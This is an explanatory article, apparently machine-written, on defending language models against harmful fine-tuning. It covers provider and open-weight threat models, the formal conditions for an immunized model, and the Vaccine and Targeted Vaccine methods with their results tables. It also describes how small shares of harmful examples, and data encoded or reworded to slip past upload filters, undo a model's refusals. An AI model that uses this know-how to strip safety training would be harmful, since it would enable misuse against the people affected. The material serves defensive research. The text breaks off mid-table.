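# Immunizing language models against later harmful fine-tuning

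## What is immunization, and which attack is it meant to stop?

Immunization is a way of training a large language model so that its safety behaviour survives later training on bad data. A company that offers such a model usually puts it through safety alignment first, which means training it to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. Customers then adapt the model by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. In late 2023, several research groups found that fine-tuning can undo the alignment. A few harmful examples in the customer's data are enough, and fine-tuning on data that includes such examples is called harmful fine-tuning. According to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), common, harmless datasets also weaken a model's refusals, though less. Immunization changes the alignment training itself, before customers fine-tune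 the model, so that the later training does less damage.

The best-known early methods, Vaccine (February 2024) and Booster (September 2024), come from one group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The group's survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gives the usual description of the attack. Much of the field's vocabulary and many of its test conditions therefore come from this group.

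### The two-stage pipeline

In the provider-controlled pipeline, a company sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI does. In the first stage, called alignment, the provider takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on safety data it has collected. In the second stage, a user uploads a file of examples, and the provider uses them to train the model on its own machines and hosts the result. The user sends questions to the customized model over the internet but never holds its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

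The attack is the provider's problem because the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, so any harmful answers come from its servers. Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of user who might cause this. Some upload harmful examples on purpose, to break the model and then hold the provider responsible for its answers. Others collect harmful examples without noticing or have no way to check for them. Huang and colleagues consider these accidental cases more common, but malicious users a more serious concern for the business.

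### Training in brief

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures prediction error. For a language model the loss on an example is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the desired answer, and close to zero when it predicts them with confidence. The computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

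new weights = old weights − η × gradient

One such move is called a gradient step, and the learning rate, η, sets its size. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is this procedure applied to example prompts and answers. Providers can also align models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings, but most immunization research builds on SFT, and "SFT" in its results tables means ordinary safety alignment without immunization. To save computation, researchers often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them.

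Two datasets matter for the defenses. The alignment dataset pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and the model's error on it is the alignment loss. The harmful dataset pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the model's error on it is the harmful loss. Harmful fine-tuning raises the alignment loss as the model stops refusing, and lowers the harmful loss as it learns to comply. Most of the Georgia Tech experiments take both datasets from BeaverTails, a 2023 collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. Its makers also trained a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless.

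### One attack, worked through

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the standard case in *Booster*. They started from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) were still using it in September 2026, when they tested a combination of Vaccine and Booster in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*. The Booster team aligned the model with ordinary SFT for 20 epochs on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

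Next, acting as the user, they uploaded 1,000 examples. Nine hundred came from SST2, a standard task in which the model labels a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. The other hundred were harmful prompts with harmful answers from BeaverTails, so the harmful ratio *p* was 10% and the sample number *n* was 1,000. Then, acting as the provider, they fine-tuned the model on this data with LoRA for 20 epochs at ten examples a step, or 2,000 steps, with a learning rate one fiftieth of the one they had used for alignment.

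Two numbers sum up the outcome. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts (here 1,000 of them) that the BeaverTails classifier labels unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on the user's own task, here 872 fresh SST2 sentences. For the model with ordinary alignment, Huang and colleagues report:

| Harmful share of the 1,000 examples | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
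|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 92.9 |

With a hundred harmful examples in the fine-tuning file, the model went from almost never answering malicious requests to answering one in three. The size of the file also matters. When 10% of the examples were harmful, a file of 500 examples led to a harmful score of 13.6, and a file of 2,500 led to a score of 75.3.

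A provider could miss all this if it checked the customized model only on sentiment sentences, because that test contains no malicious requests. In the accuracy column, the contaminated models even beat the clean one. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment had overfitted, making the model refuse harmless prompts too. If they are right, the harmful examples may have raised accuracy and reduced safety in the same way, by teaching the model to stop refusing.

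The damage also extends well beyond the hundred examples. Training on harmful data alone lowered the harmful loss both on those examples and on harmful examples the model had never seen. Training on SST2 alone raised the harmful loss slightly and barely changed the harmful score. The SST2 result is in slight tension with the 2023 finding that benign data erode safety. The likeliest explanation is that the effect depends on which benign data are used, since a narrow labelling task gives a model little practice in complying with open-ended requests.

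Harmful scores from different papers are not comparable. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples, but aligned it differently, using 50 epochs, a higher learning rate and smaller LoRA matrices. Their model with ordinary alignment scored 48.6 after clean fine-tuning and 55.2 when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The attack therefore made a poor model somewhat worse, whereas in the other paper it turned a safe model into an unsafe one. Other researchers use different measures of harm, such as having GPT-4 grade answers on a five-point scale or searching the text for stock refusal phrases.

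### Who knows and controls what

During alignment the provider controls everything about the training and knows nothing about the user: neither the task, nor the data, nor whether any of it is harmful. Akram and colleagues write the future upload as a mixture,

user data = (1 − *p*) × benign data + *p* × harmful data,

and ask the provider to preserve safety for a range of values of *p* without ever seeing a sample. The provider is not quite empty-handed, though. Researchers generally assume that it owns an alignment dataset and often a harmful dataset too, and they insist that the examples in the latter differ from those the attacker uses, since a defense that has already seen the attack proves nothing. In the Booster experiments the examples did differ, but both sets came from BeaverTails, so the provider had in effect guessed correctly what kind of harm to expect.

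Once the user uploads a file, the provider can inspect and filter it, choose the training algorithm, learning rate and number of epochs, and then test and repair the customized model. The standard threat model assumes that the user controls only the contents of the file. A service that let customers pick the number of epochs would give an attacker control over that as well, and protection can depend heavily on such settings.

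The obvious response is to filter the upload, and Huang and colleagues say in their survey that OpenAI and Google began doing so after the first attacks became public. They tested one such classifier, which missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. On the upload above, it would let through about eight of the 100 harmful examples and remove about 33 of the 900 harmless ones. Eight examples are less than 1% of the file, and in the Vaccine experiments a 1% harmful ratio raised the harmful score by only 1.2 points over clean data. A filter would therefore work quite well against the plain form of the attack.

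Filters can miss data that weakens a model's refusals. Later attack studies got harmful examples past moderation by encoding or rewording them. Others selected harmless examples that weaken refusals unusually strongly, although Huang and colleagues note that attacks with purely benign data remain weaker than attacks with harmful data. Akram and colleagues add that privacy rules or contracts may stop a provider from reading everything its customers upload. To justify its use, immunization has to work in these harder cases, but most published tests of it use the plain case of undisguised harmful data.

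### Where a defense can act

Researchers sort defenses by when they act. Immunization is an alignment-stage defense, which changes the safety training so that the model resists later harmful fine-tuning. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the user's training run, for example by mixing in safety examples, filtering the data, or keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model. A post-fine-tuning defense tries to restore the finished model's safety, for instance by setting the weights most responsible for harmful answers to zero. *Surgery* (2026) lists a fourth kind, which filters harmful text out of the pretraining data.

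The main argument for defending the model during alignment is that the provider does the extra computation only once. In the Booster experiments, alignment took 1.86 hours with the defense and 0.54 hours without, while each later fine-tuning run took 0.10 hours either way. The extra 1.3 hours equal about thirteen fine-tuning runs, and one aligned model might serve a very large number of customers. According to the survey, repeating the safety training after every request would take far too much computation and could harm performance on the customer's task. The advantage is smaller over more efficient defenses such as Lisa, which works at the fine-tuning stage and, in the same comparison, added no measurable time per request and only about 5 GB of memory.

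The other argument is that the method needs no user data. Huang and colleagues found that older techniques for stopping a neural network from forgetting what it has learned either required considerable extra computation for each request or needed the user's data during alignment, before there is a user. Vaccine needs neither user data nor a harmful dataset. Booster and several other methods need harmful examples supplied by the provider.

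Two recent papers give reasons to prefer defenses applied after alignment. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) observes that a defense may work only under certain training settings, and that repair after fine-tuning gives the provider more control over the released model. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) notes that later-stage methods apply directly to an already aligned model, whereas immunization requires redoing the alignment. In its comparison on LLaMA3-8B, alignment-stage defenses also did clearly worse when the provider's harmful data was of a different kind from the user's.

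### When the attacker holds the weights

Companies also publish models outright. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish attackers who can only upload data and observe outputs from attackers who can read and edit the weights. The second group works in the open-weight setting, where no filter blocks them and no provider picks a cautious learning rate or stops training after 20 epochs. They are limited only by their attack budget, which is the training steps, data and computing power they can use.

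The Georgia Tech survey questions whether this setting deserves the effort. It asks why anyone would attack their own copy of a model, and why the original developer should be responsible for a model that somebody else trained and hosts. It also considers the defense nearly hopeless, since the attacker can always train for longer, or could take a model that was never safe and claim that it descends from the release. The first objection is about liability, and it seems to overlook the attackers who most worry proponents of immunization. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a fraud has good reason to break their own copy, and the harm to victims is the same whoever hosts the model. The objection about difficulty is much stronger.

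Two prominent methods, representation noising (RepNoise) and TAR, are meant to stop an attacker who can download the weights, while Vaccine and Booster assume that a provider stays in control of the model. Papers often compare the two kinds of method directly. When Huang and colleagues compared RepNoise with Booster in the provider-controlled pipeline, RepNoise left the harmful score at 32.1, barely better than the 33.7 for ordinary alignment. That is a fair result for a fine-tuning service with those settings, but it may not show much about RepNoise in its intended use, because the test used a base model with no prior safety training, whereas RepNoise's own experiments started from an aligned one. Inferring in the other direction is riskier, because Vaccine and Booster were tested against a user who could not change the learning rate, and their scores don't show how well either would work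 once anyone could download the weights.

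## When does a model count as immunized?

A harmful score after one fine-tuning run measures how a model fared against one attack. It doesn't show what a longer attack would do, or whether the defense damaged the model in other ways. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) define an immunized model as one that resists harmful training, keeps its existing abilities and resists harmful data that the defender never saw. Preferably, it also remains easy to train for harmless purposes.

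### Why the attack budget is the unit of measurement

The framework builds on Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who wanted to make misuse expensive because they doubted that anyone could make it impossible. Their ideal was a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather train a new one from scratch. They compared the released model with a randomly initialized one, which has learned nothing, and defined two advantages that an attacker might get from the release:

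data advantage = best harmful-task score from the released model − best score from a random model, given the same few examples

compute advantage = cost of reaching a given score from a random model − cost of reaching it from the released model

An ideal defense brings both to zero. Going further gains little, because an attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch. For some tasks, this leaves little for a defense to achieve. Henderson and colleagues tried to stop a tiny language model from learning to identify people's gender from their biographies, and found that a randomly initialized model could do this with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. They had to replace every pronoun with "they" before the pretrained model had an advantage worth blocking.

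For large language models the ceiling is much higher, since training one from scratch costs so much. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker can't afford to do this but has plenty of harmful data. They measure the attack budget in gradient steps, because each step takes time and computing power. Counting steps also lets researchers compare defenses that all fail eventually. A single harmfulness score doesn't allow that comparison if one experimenter stops after 100 steps and another after 10,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) includes a table of earlier studies by the largest number of steps each one tried, since a claim of resistance covers only the range tested. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues for plotting harm against the number of steps, because the attacker chooses the budget after release, when the defender can no longer change anything.

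Training steps are an imperfect measure of how much fine-tuning a model can resist. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an undefended Llama-3.1-8B model until it scored above 60% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. This took about 93 steps at the lowest learning rate they tried and 10 steps at a rate thirty times higher, so they report a separate step count for each learning rate. A step with a larger batch also takes more computation, so a claim that a model resists 1,000 steps means little without the other training settings.

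### The four conditions

Write Mₜ for the ordinary aligned model after *t* steps of fine-tuning, and Iₜ for the immunized version after the same number. At *t* = 0 nobody has fine-tuned either. The function *f* measures harmfulness, for example by the harmful score written as a fraction, and *g* measures capability, such as accuracy on a benchmark. The defender also picks a threshold, φ, the most harm it will accept. (Readers who go on to the same group's paper on representation noising will find *f* and *g* the other way round.)

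Resistance comes in two strengths. A model has strong resistance if training on harmful data H never pushes it over the threshold:

f(Iₜ, H) ≤ φ for every *t*, without limit

Weak resistance allows the model to become harmful eventually. The defender tries to postpone the first step at which f(Iₜ, H) > φ until after the attacker has run out of budget. If the attacker can afford *T* steps, the defender needs

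f(Iₜ, H) ≤ φ for every *t* up to *T*

Both versions apply only to a model that starts below the threshold. A model that already writes malicious code on request has no safe behaviour to protect in that domain.

The second condition, stability, compares the two models before any attack, on reference data R that represents ordinary use:

g(I₀, R) ≈ g(M₀, R)

Without it, a defender could achieve perfect resistance by ruining the model.

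Generalization means that resistance extends to harmful examples the defender didn't have. If the harmful data is divided into two disjoint sets, H₁ and H₂, a model immunized using only H₁ should still resist fine-tuning on H₂. This is in-domain generalization if both sets contain the same kind of harm, such as toxic text. Cross-domain generalization, where the kinds of harm differ, is harder. For example, a defender might immunize a model against toxic text, and an attacker might then train it to answer dangerous questions.

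Finally, trainability means that the immunized model learns a harmless task B about as well, and about as fast, as the ordinary one:

best g(I, B) after t₁ steps ≈ best g(M, B) after t₂ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number of extra steps that the defender will tolerate.

### Why strong resistance is so demanding

No experiment can establish strong resistance, because the condition must hold however long fine-tuning continues and every experiment stops after a finite number of steps. Rosati and colleagues expect that establishing it would require a theoretical proof. In 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues still found no existing method with any theoretical guarantees.

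The condition may also be nearly impossible to meet for open-weight models. With unlimited steps and data, fine-tuning amounts to training a new model from an unusual starting point. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reset parts of a blocked network and relearn them, and they rely on the expense to deter people. Strong resistance to an attacker with unlimited steps and data would require weights that are impossible to train. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at cryptographic schemes that prevent anyone from usefully modifying the weights without authorization.

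Weak resistance can be enough for a fine-tuning service, because the provider sets the number of steps. But that number depends on the size of the file the user uploads. At the settings used in Booster, a file of 2,500 examples would take 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, so the provider has to cap the file size or require resistance up to the longest run it sells. For the same number of steps, the formal condition is probably the harsher test, because it assumes that the attacker trains only on harmful data, whereas most of a customer's file is usually harmless.

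### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider sets φ = 0.1, so it accepts at most one harmful answer in every ten answers. When an attacker fine-tunes the ordinary model on harmful data, the model passes this threshold at step 100. Under the same attack, the immunized model passes it at step 1,000. The attacker can run at most 500 steps.

The immunized model has weak resistance against this attacker, because its harmfulness is still at or below 0.1 at step 500. The ordinary model became unacceptable at step 100 and the immunized model fails at step 1,000, so the defense makes the attack take ten times as many steps. The immunized model does not have strong resistance, because an attacker with twice the budget would succeed.

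The result holds only for the learning rate and data that the attacker used. If a learning rate four times higher took the immunized model past the threshold at step 300, the same attacker could succeed with 200 steps left. The defender therefore needs the smallest number of steps that crosses the threshold under any settings an attacker could choose. The numbers also don't measure stability, since a model that answered every question with nonsense would stay below φ too.

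They also don't show that the defense slows harmful training in particular. If the ordinary model learns a customer's harmless task in 100 steps and the immunized one needs 1,000, the defense has slowed all training, and every customer has to train for longer.

A tenfold increase may also be trivial in absolute terms. The Booster paper's fine-tuning runs took about six minutes for 2,000 steps. At that speed, the defense in the example lengthens the attack from about 18 seconds to three minutes. This would matter in a service that stops training at step 500, but it would barely slow an attacker who had downloaded the weights. A realistic *T* for the open-weight setting has to reflect how many steps attackers can run, which in most cases will be far more than 500.

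### Why trainability is optional, and for whom

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. Losing trainability could be acceptable to a developer who publishes a model for use as is. They still recommend trainability because they expect that users who want only harmless training would otherwise pressure developers, or each other, to undo the defense. Trainability is also one reason they prefer the term "immunization" to Henderson's "self-destruction".

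A fine-tuning service has to keep its model adaptable to benign tasks, since customers pay for that adaptation. Later researchers have mostly required the same of open-weight models. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, include adaptation to benign tasks in their definition of immunization, and cover both fine-tuning services and open weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, make it one of three equal requirements, along with preserving the original model's performance and preventing harmful adaptation. They think a benign user should ideally get results comparable to those from the original model.

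The Georgia Tech experiments use fine-tune accuracy for this purpose, but it measures a little less than the formal condition requires. It gives the user's result at the end of a fixed run and doesn't measure whether the immunized model took longer to reach that accuracy, which would matter to a customer who pays by the amount of training.

### How to test a defense

To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues recommend varying the learning rate and the number of harmful samples or epochs, with as many samples as possible. They recommend learning rates ranging from one too low for the model to learn anything to one so high that training wrecks the model. An attacker could pick any rate in that range, so success at a single rate is very little evidence that a defense works.

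"Immunization against Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks" offers two ways to set φ, the highest level of harmfulness a model can reach after an attack and still count as immunized. The stricter one uses the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper doesn't regard the looser standard as a real defense, but accepts it as an early research goal for difficult kinds of harm. Most comparisons in this field, including the one between RepNoise and Booster, use the looser approach, ranking methods by how much they lower the harmful score compared with ordinary alignment.

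To keep the attack data separate from the defense data, an experimenter can leave one BeaverTails harm category, such as animal abuse or violent crime, out of the defense and attack with it. A more ambitious test attacks with a different type of harm altogether. To test stability, experimenters prefer standard capability benchmarks, such as MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, to a measure of how well the model predicts text. They also want evidence that the defense hasn't made the model easier to trick with clever prompts. To test trainability, they should choose a task the model does badly before training, because otherwise there is no learning to measure.

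The last piece of advice is to test the defense with attacks designed around how it works. If a defense relies on the attacker using ordinary gradient steps, the experimenter should try a training method that uses more information about the loss. This is the hardest advice to follow because the people testing a defense usually designed it, and they would have to think of the attack that breaks it.

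### The authors' own demonstration

An appendix to the framework paper shows how the tests might look in practice. The team took Llama-2-7B-chat, the version of Llama-2-7B that Meta had already safety-trained, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful BeaverTails questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The average before any attack was 1.22, which became φ. The defense was a simple one that trained the model to lower its alignment loss and raise its harmful loss:

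training loss = alignment loss − 0.1 × harmful loss

The attack then trained the immunized model on 300 harmful examples in batches of four for one epoch (75 steps). Afterwards it still scored 1.22 on 80 questions it had not trained on. Its error on 100 samples of ordinary English text, the measure of stability, had not worsened. But it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data.

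The harm score was low largely because the model's answers were missing or incoherent. After 25 steps of the attack, the model gave no answer to a sample question, and after 50 it produced strings of disconnected words. GPT-4 presumably rated these as harmless because they were useless. The defense also failed when the team raised the learning rate from 0.00008 to 0.0001. The appendix seems to describe using the same 300 examples for both defense and attack, with only the test questions kept separate, which would not meet the paper's own definition of generalization.

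Rosati and colleagues present this as an illustration and say that it establishes neither weak nor strong resistance. The attack stopped at step 75, so the experiment did not show at which step the defense would break. Later the same year, the group tested all four conditions more fully on a more sophisticated defense in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024).

### Limits of the framework

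The conditions cover only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or direct edits to the weights. The framework also excludes organizations rich enough to train their own models, a case Rosati and colleagues leave to policies that control access to computing power.

The formulas leave the choice of *f*, φ, ε and the datasets to the defender, so two researchers can apply them to the same model and disagree about whether it is immunized. This may be partly why Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* that the field lacked a precise definition of an immunized model.

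The most contentious choice is what counts as harm. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". These results partly answer the Georgia Tech survey's question of why anyone would attack their own copy of a model, since many people evidently want one without safeguards. Yet the team found no model explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes, and many of the models they did find were for role-play, fiction or research. A developer who counts explicit role-play as harm would treat people who train models for it as attackers, while another might see them as customers and want the model to remain trainable for that purpose.

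## How does Vaccine train a model to withstand shifted representations?

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine, which aims at weak resistance, after measuring what harmful fine-tuning changes inside a model.

### Harmful embedding drift

A language model turns each piece of its input text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). The intermediate lists are the model's hidden embeddings, or representations. Huang and colleagues ran the alignment examples through the model before and after a user's fine-tuning and recorded the output of each layer's attention module, which combines information from different words. They defined embedding drift as the L2 norm (the ordinary length of a vector) of the difference between the two sets of outputs.

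In a Llama-2-7B model with ordinary alignment, drift and alignment loss both grew with the share of harmful examples in the user's data. Within a single run, drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and alignment loss at about step 1,500. Vaccine calls this pattern harmful embedding drift. Its explanation is that a representation that has moved far enough no longer carries the right information about the prompt, so the model stops giving the safe answer it had learned.

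The arithmetic behind drift is simple. If an attention module multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and fine-tuning changes the matrix to *W* + Δ*W*, the new output is

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*

and the last term is the drift. This holds for any fine-tuning, including the harmless kind, because any change to the weights moves the outputs. So the formula explains why representations move, but it gives no reason why movement caused by harmful data should be especially damaging.

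### Is drift the cause?

Huang and colleagues say in their list of contributions that drift causes broken alignment, but they call this a conjecture when they present the measurements. Conjecture is the accurate description, because their curves show drift, alignment loss and harmful score rising together, which would also happen if learning harmful answers caused all three.

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) later trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its representations could drift from those of the aligned model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Learning a benign task moved the representations further than this attack did. The total distance that representations move is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is still safe.

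Drift could still cause the harm in the ordinary attack, because Lu and colleagues limited it by changing the training procedure, which a customer who only uploads a file can't do. But their result does show that keeping drift small isn't enough, since a small shift in a bad direction can do the damage. Vaccine is somewhat less exposed to this objection than a method that only limits distance, because it searches for the worst direction at each training step. However, that direction is the worst for its own alignment examples, and an attacker's data may push the model in a different one.

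### Training against the worst shift

The method adds artificial drift during alignment and trains the model to give safe answers anyway. Let *w* stand for the weights, and let ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) be a set of shifts, one for each of the *L* layers, which the computer adds to the layers' outputs. Vaccine then solves

minimize over *w*: [ maximum over ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average alignment loss with ε added ]

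The inner part finds the shift that makes the model worst at giving its safe answers. The outer part chooses weights for which even that shift does little harm. The provider sets ρ, the perturbation intensity, which caps the combined length of the shifts across all layers.

Finding the exact worst shift would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. Let *g_l* be the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the output of layer *l*, instead of the weights. For small shifts,

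loss with shifts ≈ loss without shifts + ε₁·*g*₁ + … + ε_L·*g_L*

where the dots are dot products. For a fixed total length, this sum is largest when the whole set of shifts points the same way as the whole set of gradients. The worst shift for layer *l* is therefore

ε_l = ρ × *g_l* / ‖(*g*₁, …, *g_L*)‖

The denominator is the length of all the gradients joined into one vector, so layers with larger gradients get larger shifts. The paper's appendix proves that a shift of length ρ or less can raise the approximate loss by at most ρ times the denominator, and that this choice of shift reaches that maximum.

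For example, suppose a model has two layers, the gradient has length 3 at the first and 4 at the second, and ρ = 2. The gradient's joint length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the first layer is shifted by 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the second by 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The joint length of these shifts is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2, which equals the maximum, ρ. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10, compared with 2 × 4 = 8 if only the second layer were shifted, by the full length of 2.

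Each training step runs the model on the same batch of alignment examples twice. The first forward pass computes the loss, and the first backward pass computes the gradient at each layer's output. These gradients are used to calculate the shifts. The second forward pass adds the shifts to the layers' outputs, and the second backward pass computes the gradient for the weights with the shifts in place. The optimizer then updates the original weights with this gradient and discards the shifts. Each batch needs new shifts because the direction that most increases the loss changes as the model learns. The second pair of passes roughly doubles the time per step.

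Vaccine's training is closely related to several other methods. The fast gradient sign method makes one gradient-based change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and sharpness-aware minimization makes the same kind of change to a network's weights. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge latent adversarial training, which another group developed at about the same time. It uses the same optimization problem, but it searches for the shift over several steps and is meant to remove harmful behaviour after an attack. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the extra search would make Vaccine stronger.

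Akram and colleagues, who build on Vaccine, say that it keeps a model safe in a neighbourhood around its current representations, and that a later harmful fine-tuning step would move them within exactly this neighbourhood. This holds best for the first few steps, but the attack takes thousands, and nothing keeps the accumulated drift within ρ or along the directions Vaccine trained against.

### What Vaccine achieved in its own tests

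Huang and colleagues used Vaccine to align Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, with ρ = 2 and separate LoRA adapters for alignment and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from SST2. Its harmful score was 48.2, compared with 55.2 for a model with ordinary alignment and 77.6 for one with no alignment. Sentiment accuracy was 93.8 for Vaccine and 94.4 for ordinary alignment. Elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning-stage defense that penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier learning, reached a harmful score of 50.6 but cut accuracy to 86.8.

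The team tested 500 malicious prompts, so the seven-point gain amounts to 35 fewer unsafe answers, with a standard error of about three points. They report no error bars and argue that results across many settings serve the same purpose. Vaccine did beat ordinary alignment at every harmful ratio and file size they tried, by 3.4 to 9.8 points across the ratios. This is reassuring, though many of those comparisons probably reuse the same pair of aligned models and so are not independent.

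The gains carried over to other models and tasks. Huang and colleagues label the next results as their default setting, but the Llama-2-7B figures match those they give elsewhere for a harmful ratio of 5%. AGNEWS involves sorting news articles by topic, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to open-ended requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

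| Model and user task | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task score, ordinary alignment | Task score, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| OPT-2.7B, SST2 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, SST2 | 49.8 | 43.4 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 52.6 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 68.4 | 65.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
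| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 67.8 | 54.0 | 43.1 | 44.2 |

Vaccine helped least on GSM8K. The user's dataset for that task was several times larger than for SST2, and the researchers trained on it for 50 epochs instead of 20, so the attack ran for at least ten times as many steps.

Even where Vaccine worked, the model still gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the malicious prompts after the default attack. No provider would accept that as a threshold. Vaccine also fails the stricter standard of Rosati and colleagues, which allows no more harm than the model showed before the attack. Much of the problem seems to come from the alignment. Huang and colleagues list a Vaccine model, apparently before any user fine-tuning, with a harmful score of 43.8, compared with 72.6 for the raw Llama-2-7B. If that score does predate fine-tuning, the attack added only 4.4 points.

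An answer labeled "harmless" isn't necessarily sensible either. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, the Vaccine model recommended praise and treats, and the classifier counted this as a success.

### How large a shift, and in which direction

The choice of ρ decides how much protection the provider gets and what it costs. Huang and colleagues repeated the default experiment with six values, and also recorded the alignment loss at the first and last steps of the user's fine-tuning:

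| ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Alignment loss, first step | Alignment loss, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 | 0.0041 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |

Increasing the shift intensity ρ from its smallest to its largest value lowered the harmful score by 10.2 points and accuracy by 5.4. Below ρ = 1, the method had almost no effect. Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity a weakness because a badly chosen intensity can make the defense fail or destabilize training.

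The two loss columns are harder to reconcile with the theory. With ρ = 0.01, fine-tuning raised the alignment loss about elevenfold. With ρ = 1, the loss barely rose and ended almost six times lower than with ρ = 0.01, yet both models had a harmful score of 54.4. If forgetting the alignment data explained the loss of safety, the second model should have been clearly safer. The model may have memorized its 2,000 alignment examples over 50 epochs. Vaccine could then preserve the memorized answers without preserving a general tendency to refuse, which is tested on unseen prompts.

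The direction of the shifts matters. As a control, Vaccine replaced the computed shifts with random Gaussian noise. Noise with a variance of 0.001 left accuracy at 93.8 but the harmful score at 56.4, no better than ordinary alignment. Raising the variance to 0.005 lowered accuracy by 20 points and barely improved safety. With a variance of 1, the harmful score fell to 16.6, the lowest in the comparison, but accuracy was 46.6 on a task with two possible answers, so the model was probably broken. At ρ = 2, the gradient-based shifts gave a harmful score of 49.0 with an accuracy of 93.6, and no level of noise beat them on both measures.

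This is probably because a hidden embedding has thousands of entries, and a random vector with that many entries is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss. Random noise has to be very large before it threatens the safe answers, and by then it has damaged everything else.

### Targeted Vaccine: shifting only some layers

Vaccine's formula adds a shift at every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether every layer needs one by applying Vaccine to only the first layers of Llama-2-7B and varying how many. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 of the 32 layers, compared with 23.8 with all 32. The gradient of the harmful loss was small at the outputs of roughly the last ten layers, the same layers whose shifts seemed to weaken the defense.

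Targeted Vaccine, or T-Vaccine, turns this into a sampling rule. Every 200 training steps, the computer runs a batch of harmful examples through the model and records the length *s_l* of the gradient at each layer. It then gives layer *l* the probability

*p_l* = *s_l* / (*s*₁ + … + *s_L*)

At each step it draws eight layers using these probabilities and freezes the rest. If two layers had harmful gradients of length 3 and 1, the first would be three times as likely to be drawn. The two passes then proceed as in Vaccine, except that only the sampled layers receive shifts, and the allowance ρ is divided among them alone. Unlike Vaccine, this method requires the provider to have harmful examples (the team used 200).

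With 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful, Liu and colleagues report the following for Llama-2-7B:

| Alignment method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 30.9 | 95.0 | 33.8 |
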